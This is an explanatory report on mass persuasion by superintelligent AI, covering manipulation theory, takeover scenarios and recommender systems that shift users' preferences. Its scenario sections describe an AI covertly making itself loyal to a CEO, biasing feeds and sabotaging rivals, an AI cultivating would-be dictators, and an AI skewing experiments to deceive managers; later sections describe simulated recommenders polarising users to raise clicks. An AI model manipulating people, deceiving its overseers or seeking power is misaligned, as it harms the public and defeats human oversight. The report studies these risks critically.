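# Mass persuasion by superintelligent AI: psychological pressure, rewards and social norms

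## What does it mean to steer a population?

Mass persuasion by superintelligent AI would mean a very capable AI system directing the beliefs and conduct of large populations without force. The system would put emotional pressure on people, offer them rewards and shape what they consider normal, until they gave up personal data or stopped relying on their own judgement. Advertisers, governments and religious movements have long used all of these methods. The claim about AI is that one system could use them more skilfully than any human, on millions of people at once, and tailor them to each person.

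A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including those that require social skill. Companies use the word more loosely. In Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg called the launch of a personal assistant and a new model milestones toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". Steering is the broadest term for the kind of influence this report covers. It means changing what many people believe, want or do in a direction that the system or its owner has chosen or benefits from.

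Two kinds of software, recommender systems and chatbots, already mediate much of what people read. A recommender system chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as posts on Facebook or programmes on a streaming service. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, explains that developers often tune these systems to a single measure, such as sales or time spent. Engagement means measured use of this sort, including clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. Chatbots can have engagement targets too. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session and reached 23, compared with an average of nine in text exchanges between people.

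The audiences are very large. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and Meta counted an average of 3.64 billion people a day on its apps in September 2026. Meta's count includes WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook and Instagram, so some of those people may only send messages and never scroll through a ranked feed.

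### Kinds of influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work later. She might argue that summer customers shop late and that longer hours would bring in more commission. This is persuasion, because she gives reasons that the staff can inspect and reject. If the argument fails, she might offer overtime pay, an incentive that changes their options. Threatening to fire anyone who refuses is coercion, because it removes every acceptable alternative. Staff who give in still know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they complied. If the manager has no authority to fire anyone, the same threat is manipulation, because it works through a false belief.

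Susser and colleagues classify offering overtime pay as persuasion, since the offer is made openly and staff can refuse it. Treating incentives as a separate category is clearer, because money can get people to act even when no argument has convinced them.

Scholars disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues say that a manipulator influences a person's decision without their awareness, usually by exploiting some weakness in how people decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage the person's capacity for reflection. He objects that hiddenness is hard to define, and asks whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also disclose the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there. They say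 the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings to drive smokers to drink.

Both views fit a broader definition of manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their deliberation. This definition can include a blatant guilt trip, which Susser and colleagues exclude because the target notices it. That makes it useful for studying software, since much of the pressure in apps is plainly visible.

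Susser and colleagues also require intent, which is hard to apply to AI. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe, through conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that the model was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him. *Artificial Influence* leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion because it is hard to know whether to attribute intentions to such a system. Steering does not require intent either. A feed that changes its users' tastes as a by-product of maximising viewing time steers them, even if nobody planned it.

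"Manipulate" is also a success term. Like "deceive" but unlike "lie", it applies only when the attempt works. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about reaching teenagers with advertisements when they felt insecure; Facebook called the report misleading. Even on the newspaper's reading, the document would show only a manipulative practice, and evidence that teenagers were manipulated would have to come from what they went on to think or buy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, goes further, arguing that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to demonstrate it empirically. The claim about superintelligence ends with people giving up their own judgement, which a list of manipulative techniques, however long, does not establish.

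### Nudges and norms

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its current meaning in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that predictably shifts behaviour without banning any option or changing its cost much. Their stock example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

In *'Hypernudge'* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung describes nudges that software adjusts continuously using personal data. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which compels the driver. The hump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances. Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic, and if the driver ignores a suggested turn, it suggests a new route from the car's current position. Software of this kind adjusts the choices it offers each person in response to that person's behaviour and to trends across the whole population.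 It also sends the data back to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes. A hump slows one or two cars at a time, whereas a single change at Facebook can reach millions of people. Yeung concludes that hypernudges are extraordinarily powerful, but she bases this on their design, and only measurement can establish how much they change behaviour.

Nudges act on a person's own choice. Social norms work through what a person believes about everybody else. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, builds them out of preferences and expectations, and the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives an exact definition. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow it on two conditions:

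- Each of these people believes that enough others follow R in S (an empirical expectation).
- Each believes that enough others expect her to follow it, and may reward or punish her accordingly (a normative expectation; for some people the possibility of sanctions is essential, for others it is irrelevant).

The population follows the norm when enough of these people believe that both conditions hold. How many is enough varies, because each person has her own threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will.

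The conditional preference separates norms from habits. Bicchieri would brush her teeth whatever other people did, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Expectations can be wrong. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Correcting that estimate, or making it less accurate, might change what landlords did without changing any landlord's private opinion. Bicchieri accepts that norms can be cued and therefore manipulated, but she does not think this is easy, because the manipulator has to predict how people will read a situation and which of several norms a cue will bring to mind.

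### Four hard cases

Real products rarely fit neatly under one definition. Defaults, the settings that apply until someone changes them, are an example. Mediasat reports that OpenAI has switched on its always-running agents, called dots, by default in the workspaces of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. A default is a nudge as long as it is easy to change, but not if the switch is buried under six menus. Whether it is manipulative depends on whether the people it affects could guess its purpose. Uber's app sends drivers the next ride request before the current ride has ended, so they keep driving unless they decide to stop. Drivers may never think of this as a choice somebody made for them.

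A streak is the number of consecutive days a person has used an app, and a reminder warns that it is about to end. Uber has sent similar messages to drivers who try to log off, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Susser and colleagues describe this as an attempt to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. Yet their own test makes it hard to call the message manipulation, because the driver can see it and easily guess why Uber sent it. They say elsewhere that friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink are not manipulating him, because they are tempting him openly. But the driver may not see that the $330 figure is arbitrary. On the broader definition, the message is manipulative if it keeps him driving by stopping him from considering whether another hour is worth it. By contrast, a language learner who asks her app for a nightly reminder has arranged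 the pressure for her own purposes.

Suppose a company offers cash for a scan of a person's iris. If the terms are clear, this is an ordinary incentive rather than a nudge, because it works by paying people. Susser and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, hold that an incentive becomes coercive when the alternatives are unacceptable, which depends on the person's circumstances. The threat of dismissal, for example, means little to someone with another job waiting. By the same reasoning, a person who cannot afford food may be unable to refuse a sum that a salaried office worker would easily turn down. Calling that coercion by the company is still a stretch, because the company did not make the person poor. But if the company conceals what it will do with the scan, the payment becomes part of a manipulation, whatever the recipient's income.

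The most contested case is a true argument chosen to suit one listener's fears. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception instead. A true argument counts as persuasion under this definition. Susser and colleagues would look at how the argument reached the listener. In one of their examples, friends who know that a man worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. They count this as manipulation, even though the articles are accurate and he endorses the result, because his friends' plan influenced him without his knowledge.

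That verdict seems too strict for ordinary life, because doctors and friends choose their words for the listener all the time. A workable test is whether the listener would weigh the argument differently if he knew why he in particular had received it. A patient who learns that her doctor mentioned her children to get her to stop smoking will probably give the argument the same weight. A voter may not, if she learns that software detected her fear of burglary and showed her only true reports of burglaries. She can check whether each report is true, but she has no way to check how the reports were selected.

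### What people can hand over

"Handing over minds or data" covers losses of very different severity. Losing attention is the least serious, because although users can't get back an hour spent on a feed, they can close the app tomorrow. Records of behaviour (what a person clicked, bought, watched or typed) are harder to recover, because old copies stay in use even if the person stops producing new ones, sometimes for purposes nobody had thought of when the company collected them. Losing control of data from the body and brain is more serious still. People can't change their irises after a leak the way they can change a password, and future software may infer more from recordings of brain activity than anyone can today.

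People give up everyday judgement in a different way, by asking a machine and acting on its answer. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, an OpenAI manager said that ChatGPT's users had moved into questions about health and money over the past year. People can ask for advice without deferring to it, and products can leave the decision to them. Mediasat notes that a dot can pay for purchases on its user's behalf, but the user confirms every payment. Users would begin to defer if they confirmed payments without looking. They could go back to judging for themselves as long as they still had the skill and somewhere else to turn for advice.

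The most extreme case, which is speculative, is a copy of a person's mind: a working model detailed enough to think as that person does. If such a copy were possible, whoever held it could duplicate it, question it or test arguments on it, and the original person would have no way to get it back.

These losses rank differently by size than by permanence. A person who relies on a chatbot for every decision gives up more than someone who has one iris scan, but the reliance may be easier to undo.

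### Average opinions and particular acts

Claims about mass influence often confuse slightly shifting the average opinion of a large group with getting particular people to do a particular thing. Experiments mostly measure the average. Researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, expose some of them to a message or a conversation, and compare that group's average rating with a control group's. The difference is the effect in percentage points. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with chatbots moved political attitudes by about 10 points.

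An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty while the rest stayed put. The figure also describes only people's answers. *Artificial Influence* uses a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues between an opinion, which is a person's usual reply to a question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something and is closer to action. Hovland's group also warned that people may seem persuaded but show no lasting change in behaviour.

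Small average shifts can still matter a great deal when an institution adds up many people's choices. If two in every hundred voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by four points, enough to decide a close election, whichever voters switched. Persuading a particular engineer to reveal a password is different, because she may still refuse even if her sympathy for the request rises by ten points.

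Scale makes it easier to get some people to do something drastic. If a message had that effect on only one person in 100,000, an audience of 1.2 billion would yield 12,000 such people. But the sender could not choose who they were, so they would be of little use to a plan that needed one particular official. Experimental effects also don't carry over unchanged to such an audience, because researchers pay participants to use the chatbot. Outside the laboratory, someone has to get people's attention first, which Simon considers harder than being persuasive.

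## Why think a superintelligence could do it?

Most of the case for mass steering comes from essays, forecasts and scenarios that writers on AI have published since 2014. It rests on five premises:

1. People respond predictably to messages, rewards and perceived norms.
2. A capable enough system would find these levers and combine them better than any human organisation.
3. The system would have access to much of the population's attention.
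4. The system, or whoever owns it, would have a reason to steer people.
5. Scepticism, rivals and institutions would not stop it.

All five premises have to hold. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 33% chance. But strength in one premise can make up for weakness in another. For example, a system that talks to people for hours every day would need less skill than one that gets thirty seconds with them.

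The first premise is easy to accept for groups. A shop can predict that a discount will bring in more customers without knowing who they will be.

### How much skill would it take?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the second premise its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to act in ways that suited its plans. An AI that lacked this skill at first could develop it later if it was good at AI research.

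Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In persuasion, that would mean outperforming all the world's advertisers, political parties and churches put together.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumes too much about what intelligence can do. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous physical power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. On this view, a system could understand exactly why a person holds a belief and still be unable to change that belief.

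Kokotajlo (2020) assumed much less than Bostrom. In *Persuasion Tools*, he argued that software could become a powerful persuader well before it matched people at everything else. Most of the tools he described already existed in weak form, such as programs that test political messages, feeds that select the news, and chatbots. He also imagined a "coach" that reads a conversation and suggests what its user should say next, drugs that make people suggestible, and an input that reliably makes its target agree to a request. He expected such an input to work only against other AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and try huge numbers of inputs on it, but can't do this to a person.

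Kokotajlo expected persuasion to improve mainly because AI would have more data. Some strategies work only on certain people and in a certain order, and no human propagandist has enough conversations to discover them. In his invented example, a program learns from millions of conversations how to unsettle a particular type of person with an awkward question. If the program then sympathises and changes the subject, half of these people accept a related argument a week later, compared with 10% otherwise. Such a program would also learn faster than past propagandists, who had to rely on slow and unreliable signs of success.

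Modest gains could matter too. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a tool that makes an idea 10% better at spreading. If that advantage held through twenty rounds of retelling, the idea would reach nearly seven times as many people in the last round as it would have without the tool.

Kokotajlo thought persuasion tools would probably improve slowly, defences would improve too, and public reasoning would get somewhat worse overall. He did not expect a catastrophe, and gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

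### Time and trust

Barnes addressed the third premise in *Risks from AI persuasion* (about 2021). She found no clear examples of an easy way to influence people on a large scale, and thought the main bottleneck was personal attention. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do. A political party can't give every voter a new friend, but a company with a good enough chatbot could come close.

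She defined three kinds of persuasive system. Each would have its effect on about half of the people who used it.

| System | Effect on the user | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | The user knows that the AI may be lying and can fake videos, but after talking to it trusts it over other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion bot | After some months the user has an emotional bond with it, and its controllable opinions carry about as much weight as those of a charismatic partner | 30% |
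| Assistant bot | The user finds it reliable on everyday matters, so turns to it on questions that are hard to check and lets it filter the news | 30% |

The percentages are her estimates of the chance that each system would become technically possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans. She assumed about $100 million of dedicated effort on top of general progress in AI, and called the numbers "very made-up". They do not measure how likely mass persuasion is today, because they are a past forecast of which ability would arrive first.

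The highly competent persuader would only have to bring people back for another conversation before the effect of the last one wore off, so it would not need to change anyone's mind permanently. The assistant bot would gain influence the way a good mechanic does. Customers whose cars run well after each repair start to believe the mechanic about parts they cannot see. Their trust is reasonable, which makes it hard for them to notice if the advice later starts to serve someone else. An assistant also would not have to compete for attention as an advertisement does, since its users would come to it for help.

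Barnes also estimated the cost of training such a system. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then reported their opinions. Companies with over a billion users now have far more conversations than that without paying for them, but few of those users report whether their views have changed. Barnes recognised that reported changes may not last.

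### Who would do the steering?

Writers who accept the first three premises still disagree about the fourth. Some imagine an AI that influences people because their help, or at least their inaction, serves its own goal. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) describes how such an AI might pick a number of ambitious people, help them all gain power, and put more effort into those who made progress. The post does not present this as the fastest route to power for an AI, but considers it possible because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon managed something similar without AI. Twentieth-century dictators could order whole countries to build weapons and infrastructure, and an AI that controlled such a person would have that power too.

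The post's author also thinks that willing helpers would be easy to find. Some chatbot users have already developed delusions and acted against their own interests, apparently under the influence of an AI persona. The author concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases are therefore weak evidence about company directors or generals, who would matter more to a plan to take over a country. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* considers a milder possibility, in which an AI with unusual values gradually changes what people care about without ever seizing control of anything.

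A human owner might direct the AI instead. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which a CEO secretly makes his company's AIs loyal to him. By late 2028, a superintelligence called Agent-5 runs the ranking software of most social media sites, or at least writes its code. It slightly promotes favourable stories about the CEO and demotes unfavourable ones. It also writes his speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post. Other ambitious people get the same services, but Agent-5 does better work for the CEO and his allies, and sometimes sabotages his rivals. The CEO becomes extremely popular and ends up controlling the government from behind a powerless president. People joke about his dominance at first, and are used to it by the time it is official.

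The story assumes that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. It also assumes that one company is far ahead of the rest and that its head wants power. Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the story, estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a CEO will use AI to become dictator, if AI itself does not take over. That range covers every method, including military force. In a discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner said that an earlier draft had ended in a military coup. Kastner dropped it, reasoning that a superintelligence able to defeat an army could probably find a less heavy-handed way to win.

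An outsider could not tell this scenario from one in which the AI has its own goal. Kastner points out that an AI loyally helping the CEO would behave just like one that was using him and meant to turn on him later. The CEO could not tell the difference either, which might deter some people from trying.

Owners also have ordinary commercial and political reasons to steer people. Barnes noted that companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and guessed that worldwide spending on propaganda was in the tens of billions. She added that a company could produce a manipulative system without meaning to. An assistant trained on customer ratings could learn to tell people what they wanted to hear.

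Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any AI planning it. They say that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Firms depended on workers and customers, governments on taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas on people to repeat them. AI could reduce all of these forms of dependence. A company that kept strict human oversight of its decisions would lose business to one that let AI decide faster, so even managers who wanted to stay in control would feel pressure to give it up.

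Something similar could happen to culture. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. An ideology that AI systems could write, refine and spread would depend much less on its human followers. AI companions could offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another. As more conversation and entertainment passed through AI, people who opted out would lose more of their social lives. Kulveit and colleagues do not think people would necessarily feel deprived. They compare the outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have used modern tools to produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences while remaining marginal in the countries around them.

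The Washington Times (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI models could "kind of accidentally take over the world". In the future he describes, people come to rely on systems they cannot understand, and society drifts in a strange direction without anyone intending harm.

Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of these accounts to rule out because it requires neither a scheming AI nor a power-hungry CEO. It also predicts the least, because competition favours whatever sells or spreads, and that may pull different groups in different directions. Kulveit and colleagues support their account of culture mainly with historical analogies. The drift they describe counts as steering only when it benefits a system or its owner.

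### Would people be easy to manipulate?

Barnes objects to the second premise on evolutionary grounds. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation themselves, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to change a person's important decisions. The historical record seems to fit this argument. MKUltra, a secret American research programme on mind control, had little success, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also concluded that AI would surpass people in mathematics long before it surpassed them in persuasion, because evolution never strongly favoured mathematical ability in humans.

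Barnes replies that the objection mainly applies to brief encounters with people we have no reason to trust. Humans learn most of what they know from others and could not do so if they resisted everyone equally. A companion or assistant would have months to earn trust. Ancestral manipulators also could not test their methods on millions of people, so resistance to them may offer little protection against a system that can. This second argument is more speculative, because nobody knows whether better methods exist. The argument about trust is convincing, but it makes the whole case depend on access. If persuasion takes months of trusted contact, it can fail because people stop using the system before then.

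Influencing groups also isn't the same as controlling individuals. One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* objected that plenty of research shows how to nudge large categories of people, but none shows how to get particular people to do distinct things, except perhaps through blackmail. Kastner answered that Agent-5 might not need extraordinary charm, because it could have the political skill of the best humans, know what every important person wanted, and coordinate its dealings with all of them at once.

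Another reader suggested that an AI running a company's experiments could bias the results towards the decision it favours, without having to charm anyone. The managers would then believe they were following the evidence. This is a better answer than Kastner's, because it identifies how a specific decision by a specific person could change. But it works by deception, which a second team could expose by repeating the experiments.

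### Would rivals and institutions stop it?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of its author's argument with a friend, who thought power had something like an efficient market. In an efficient financial market, traders quickly buy up anything underpriced, so bargains are rare. The friend reasoned that if there were an easy way to gain power, someone would already have used it, and that anyone who tried would meet resistance from everyone else who wanted power.

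The post cites dictators in response. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans long before carrying them out, which suggests that they did not succeed by luck alone. But a list of successful dictators leaves out equally ruthless people who never gained power. It shows that one person can take over a country, but it is weak evidence of how often a skilled person who tries will succeed.

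Backing many people at once is meant to deal with this problem. If each had a 1% chance, a hundred independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The attempts would hardly be independent, though, because one exposed helper could alert the authorities to the rest.

A reader of Kastner's scenario argued that, because many rivals also push hard for power, slightly biased feeds and a little sabotage would multiply the CEO's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. That would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1%. But if the CEO already had a 30% chance, the same tenfold increase in odds would raise it to about 81%. Kastner accordingly stressed that the CEO begins with power and prestige.

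The same reader doubted that TikTok could have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power by adjusting its feed, and thought that any large shift would be obvious to the people losing out. The AI would then also have to discredit its critics, which is much riskier than quiet nudging. Another reader answered that Agent-5 would be millions of coordinated copies rather than one politician, and so might succeed with only expert skill. The first reader eventually accepted that an AI with the "wildly superhuman" political ability that the story assumes would probably succeed. Whether such ability would appear soon, or be that useful if it did, remained in dispute.

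Rivals might have persuasive AIs of their own. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* hoped this would spread power more evenly, since many more people could compete for it. Someone replied that the most capable AI needs extremely expensive machinery, and its owners might keep the benefits. Kastner's story avoids the problem of rivals by putting one company well ahead. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivalry offers no protection, because competition itself leads people to hand over control. Rivalry is therefore a reason to doubt that a single AI or owner would take over, but it does little to prevent gradual disempowerment.

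The last objection is that societies adapt. The friend in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observed that a hacker can suddenly take control of a computer, whereas people notice strange events and push back. Kulveit and colleagues agree that societies develop "cultural antibodies", and give spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction as examples of dangers the public has come to recognise. But this took decades, and they expect AI to produce subtler versions of these dangers faster than people can learn about them.

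How well people adapt probably depends on whether anyone can see the harm. People learn to spot fraudulent emails because victims lose money and warn others. A gradual change in what seems normal produces few obvious victims to give such warnings. Defenders could also use AI to detect manipulation, which is one reason Kokotajlo expects the overall shift to be modest. Barnes warns that people who fear manipulation may use such defences to let in only material that matches their existing ideology, and that parents may do the same for their children. They would be harder for outsiders to steer but also less likely to discover their own mistakes.

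### What would consent be worth?

The novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, published online in late 2012 by a writer known as Iceman, takes the argument to its extreme. In the story, a games company builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to run an online game based on the cartoon series *My Little Pony*. Its only goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It invents a way to move human minds permanently into the game, which destroys the person's body. Its programming forbids it to do this without consent or to coerce anyone directly. According to the wiki TV Tropes, almost everyone on Earth ends up agreeing.

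Many of the first to go are terminally ill, and the offer clearly appeals to them. The AI looks for a weakness in others. It wins over David, a lonely young man, by telling him that attractive women only want "bad boys" and that he has no future in dating. Players do what the AI wants to earn points and badges, which bring only bragging rights, because people like to see a number go up. Lars, a businessman who backed the scheme for the money, is harder to convince. He agrees after getting drunk on a single virtual beer, apparently because the AI has injected alcohol into his blood. The rule requires consent, but it does not require the person to be sober or to understand the consequences.

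The people who have already left also make it easier for the AI to persuade the rest. As workers in essential but unpleasant jobs move into the game, life outside gets worse, and Lars finds less and less to spend his money on. Suppose a woman values ordinary life at 100 and life in the game at 80, and ordinary life loses 5 points whenever another tenth of the population leaves. At first she refuses. Once half the population has gone, ordinary life is worth 75 to her, so she accepts. She would still have preferred a world in which nobody left, and the AI never had to change her opinion of the game.

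Her consent counts for less than it appears to. Unlike the company that pays a poor person for an iris scan, Celest-A.I. caused the conditions that make refusal unbearable. That brings its offer much closer to coercion, even though it never threatens her. Lars's consent counts for even less, since he was drunk, which the AI had arranged. The terminally ill patients have the best claim to have chosen freely, because they would have been dying whether or not the game existed.

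Even these patients have to trust that the mind in the game will be them and not merely someone with their memories. Philosophers disagree about this, and asking the copies can't settle it, because they would remember agreeing and feel that they had survived either way. The AI has a strong reason to encourage patients to believe that they will survive.

Even if people are truly happy with the bargain afterwards, that cannot justify their original decision if the AI produced both the happiness and the wish for it. Lars hates his first month in the game, then asks the AI to alter his mind so that he enjoys being a pony. He discovers that it had arranged events to lead him to that request, knowing that he would have refused at the start. According to *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, readers split evenly between calling the story a utopia and calling it a horrifying dystopia, and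 a typical reader thought that life in the game would be hell but still better than the present world.

The novella is not evidence that a real system could do any of this, because an author decides what will work on the characters. It is more useful for testing whether consent is a good safeguard. A stricter rule could have required people to be sober, well informed and free to change their minds until the last moment. That would have protected Lars at the game centre, but it would not have preserved ordinary life for those who wanted to stay, since each departure could have met the rule and still left those who stayed worse off.

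## Why would an engagement algorithm change its users?

Users of a feed may click more once their tastes have changed. If so, a system that maximises clicks over a long enough period will score higher by changing those tastes, and training may lead it to do so. A lasting change in a user's tastes caused by what the system shows them is called a preference shift. Whether feeds cause preference shifts for this reason depends on how companies train them and on how people's tastes respond to what they see.

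### How a feed learns

Most large video recommenders work in four stages, described in *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024). First, the system picks a short list of candidates from the whole catalogue. A model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, such as how likely she is to click and how long she would watch. Next, the system uses a formula to combine these predictions into a single score and sorts the candidates by it. Finally, extra rules adjust the order, for example to add variety.

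In its simplest form, the formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. If the probability of a click has a weight of 1 and each expected minute of viewing has a weight of 0.1, a video with a 20% chance of a click and four expected minutes scores 0.6. It ranks above a video with a 40% chance of a click and one expected minute, which scores 0.5. Different weights could reverse the order with the same predictions.

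The company uses records of what the user does to update the model that ranks her later pages. These records cover only the items that earlier versions of the system showed. If a user has never come across opera on the app, her history gives little idea of whether she would enjoy it. YouTube therefore occasionally moves a random video to the top of its ranking to see how people respond.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The users can change because individuals develop new interests or because different people use the service, as when inflammatory news drives moderate readers away. Both can make the average reader more extreme, but only the first changes individual people's preferences.

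### One click or many

Let $s_t$ be the user's state in round $t$, which includes her tastes, mood and history, and let $r(s_t, a)$ be the engagement expected if the system shows her item $a$. A system that maximises the next click chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; r(s_t, a).$$

A system that maximises total engagement looks for a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing an item in every state, that gives the highest value of

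$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad \text{where } s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of rounds that count, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later clicks worth less than immediate ones. The expression on the right means that the user's next state depends partly on what the system shows her now. Her state is fixed in the first formula, so only in the second can the system raise the total by changing it.

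Suppose a user clicks item A with probability 0.5 whenever it appears. She clicks item B with probability 0.4 the first three times she sees it, but by then she likes it more and clicks with probability 0.8 from then on. Over ten rounds, A yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks, while B yields 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8. They tie at 2.0 clicks after four rounds, and B yields more over any longer period. An algorithm that maximizes total clicks over all ten rounds would therefore show B and change the user's preferences, while one that maximizes only the next click would keep showing A. If the rounds continued indefinitely and each round's clicks were weighted $\gamma$ times as much as the previous round's, B would have the higher weighted total whenever $\gamma$ was above about 0.63.

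This assumes that the far-sighted learner can predict the effect of showing B three times. If no user in its records has ever seen B three times, it has no direct evidence that changing the user would increase clicks in the long run. A one-step learner might also change the user, even without any incentive to do so. It might show B three times by chance while testing random items. B would then be the better choice for the next click, so the system would keep showing it.

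A longer horizon can also protect users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but makes people trust the feed less. A one-step system would choose it every time. A system with a longer horizon would take the later losses into account and avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But the paper also proves that a sufficiently long horizon creates an incentive to change users in a simple class of cases, where the user has two possible states, the change is irreversible, and average engagement after the change is higher than the system could achieve without it. In the example above, average engagement is 0.8 after the change and at most 0.5 without it.

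### What happened to simulated users

Krueger and colleagues studied incentives that a learner has but does not act on. In one test, a learner played a game against its own past choices. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. The learners counted only their immediate reward, so they should have refused to cooperate, and they almost always refused when trained on their own.

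The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. At regular intervals, it replaced the lowest-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Learners that had happened to cooperate earlier now received the benefits, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. Large populations often came to cooperate, although no learner placed any value on the future.

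In a simulated news service, adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, the outer loop produced less change than ordinary training. In this small model, at least, only a fairly capable system benefited from changing its users.

A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning learns which actions lead to reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as the possibility that such a system learns to influence people's interests because this increases its later reward. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, click the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends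 are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics next. The system's reward therefore depends on interests it never observes, and its recommendations may in turn affect those interests.

In their simulation, a system recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Some research suggests that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions, so the researchers made simulated users more likely to click articles from their own side after seeing one from the other, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

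The trained system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to infer what a user liked. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before switching in the second half to mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because opposing articles had no useful effect on that user.

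A much simpler program got about as many clicks. It recommended sources at random for ten rounds, then kept recommending the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a harmless one worked about as well. The result also means that tampering with users brought in very few extra clicks, so a company that could detect it could forbid it and lose almost no clicks.

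*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for predicting and limiting how a recommender changes its users' tastes. The method trains a model on records of what users were offered and what they chose, then uses it to predict how tastes would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The recommender's training can then include a penalty for moving users away from the tastes they started with, or from the tastes they would have developed if a feed had shown them items at random.

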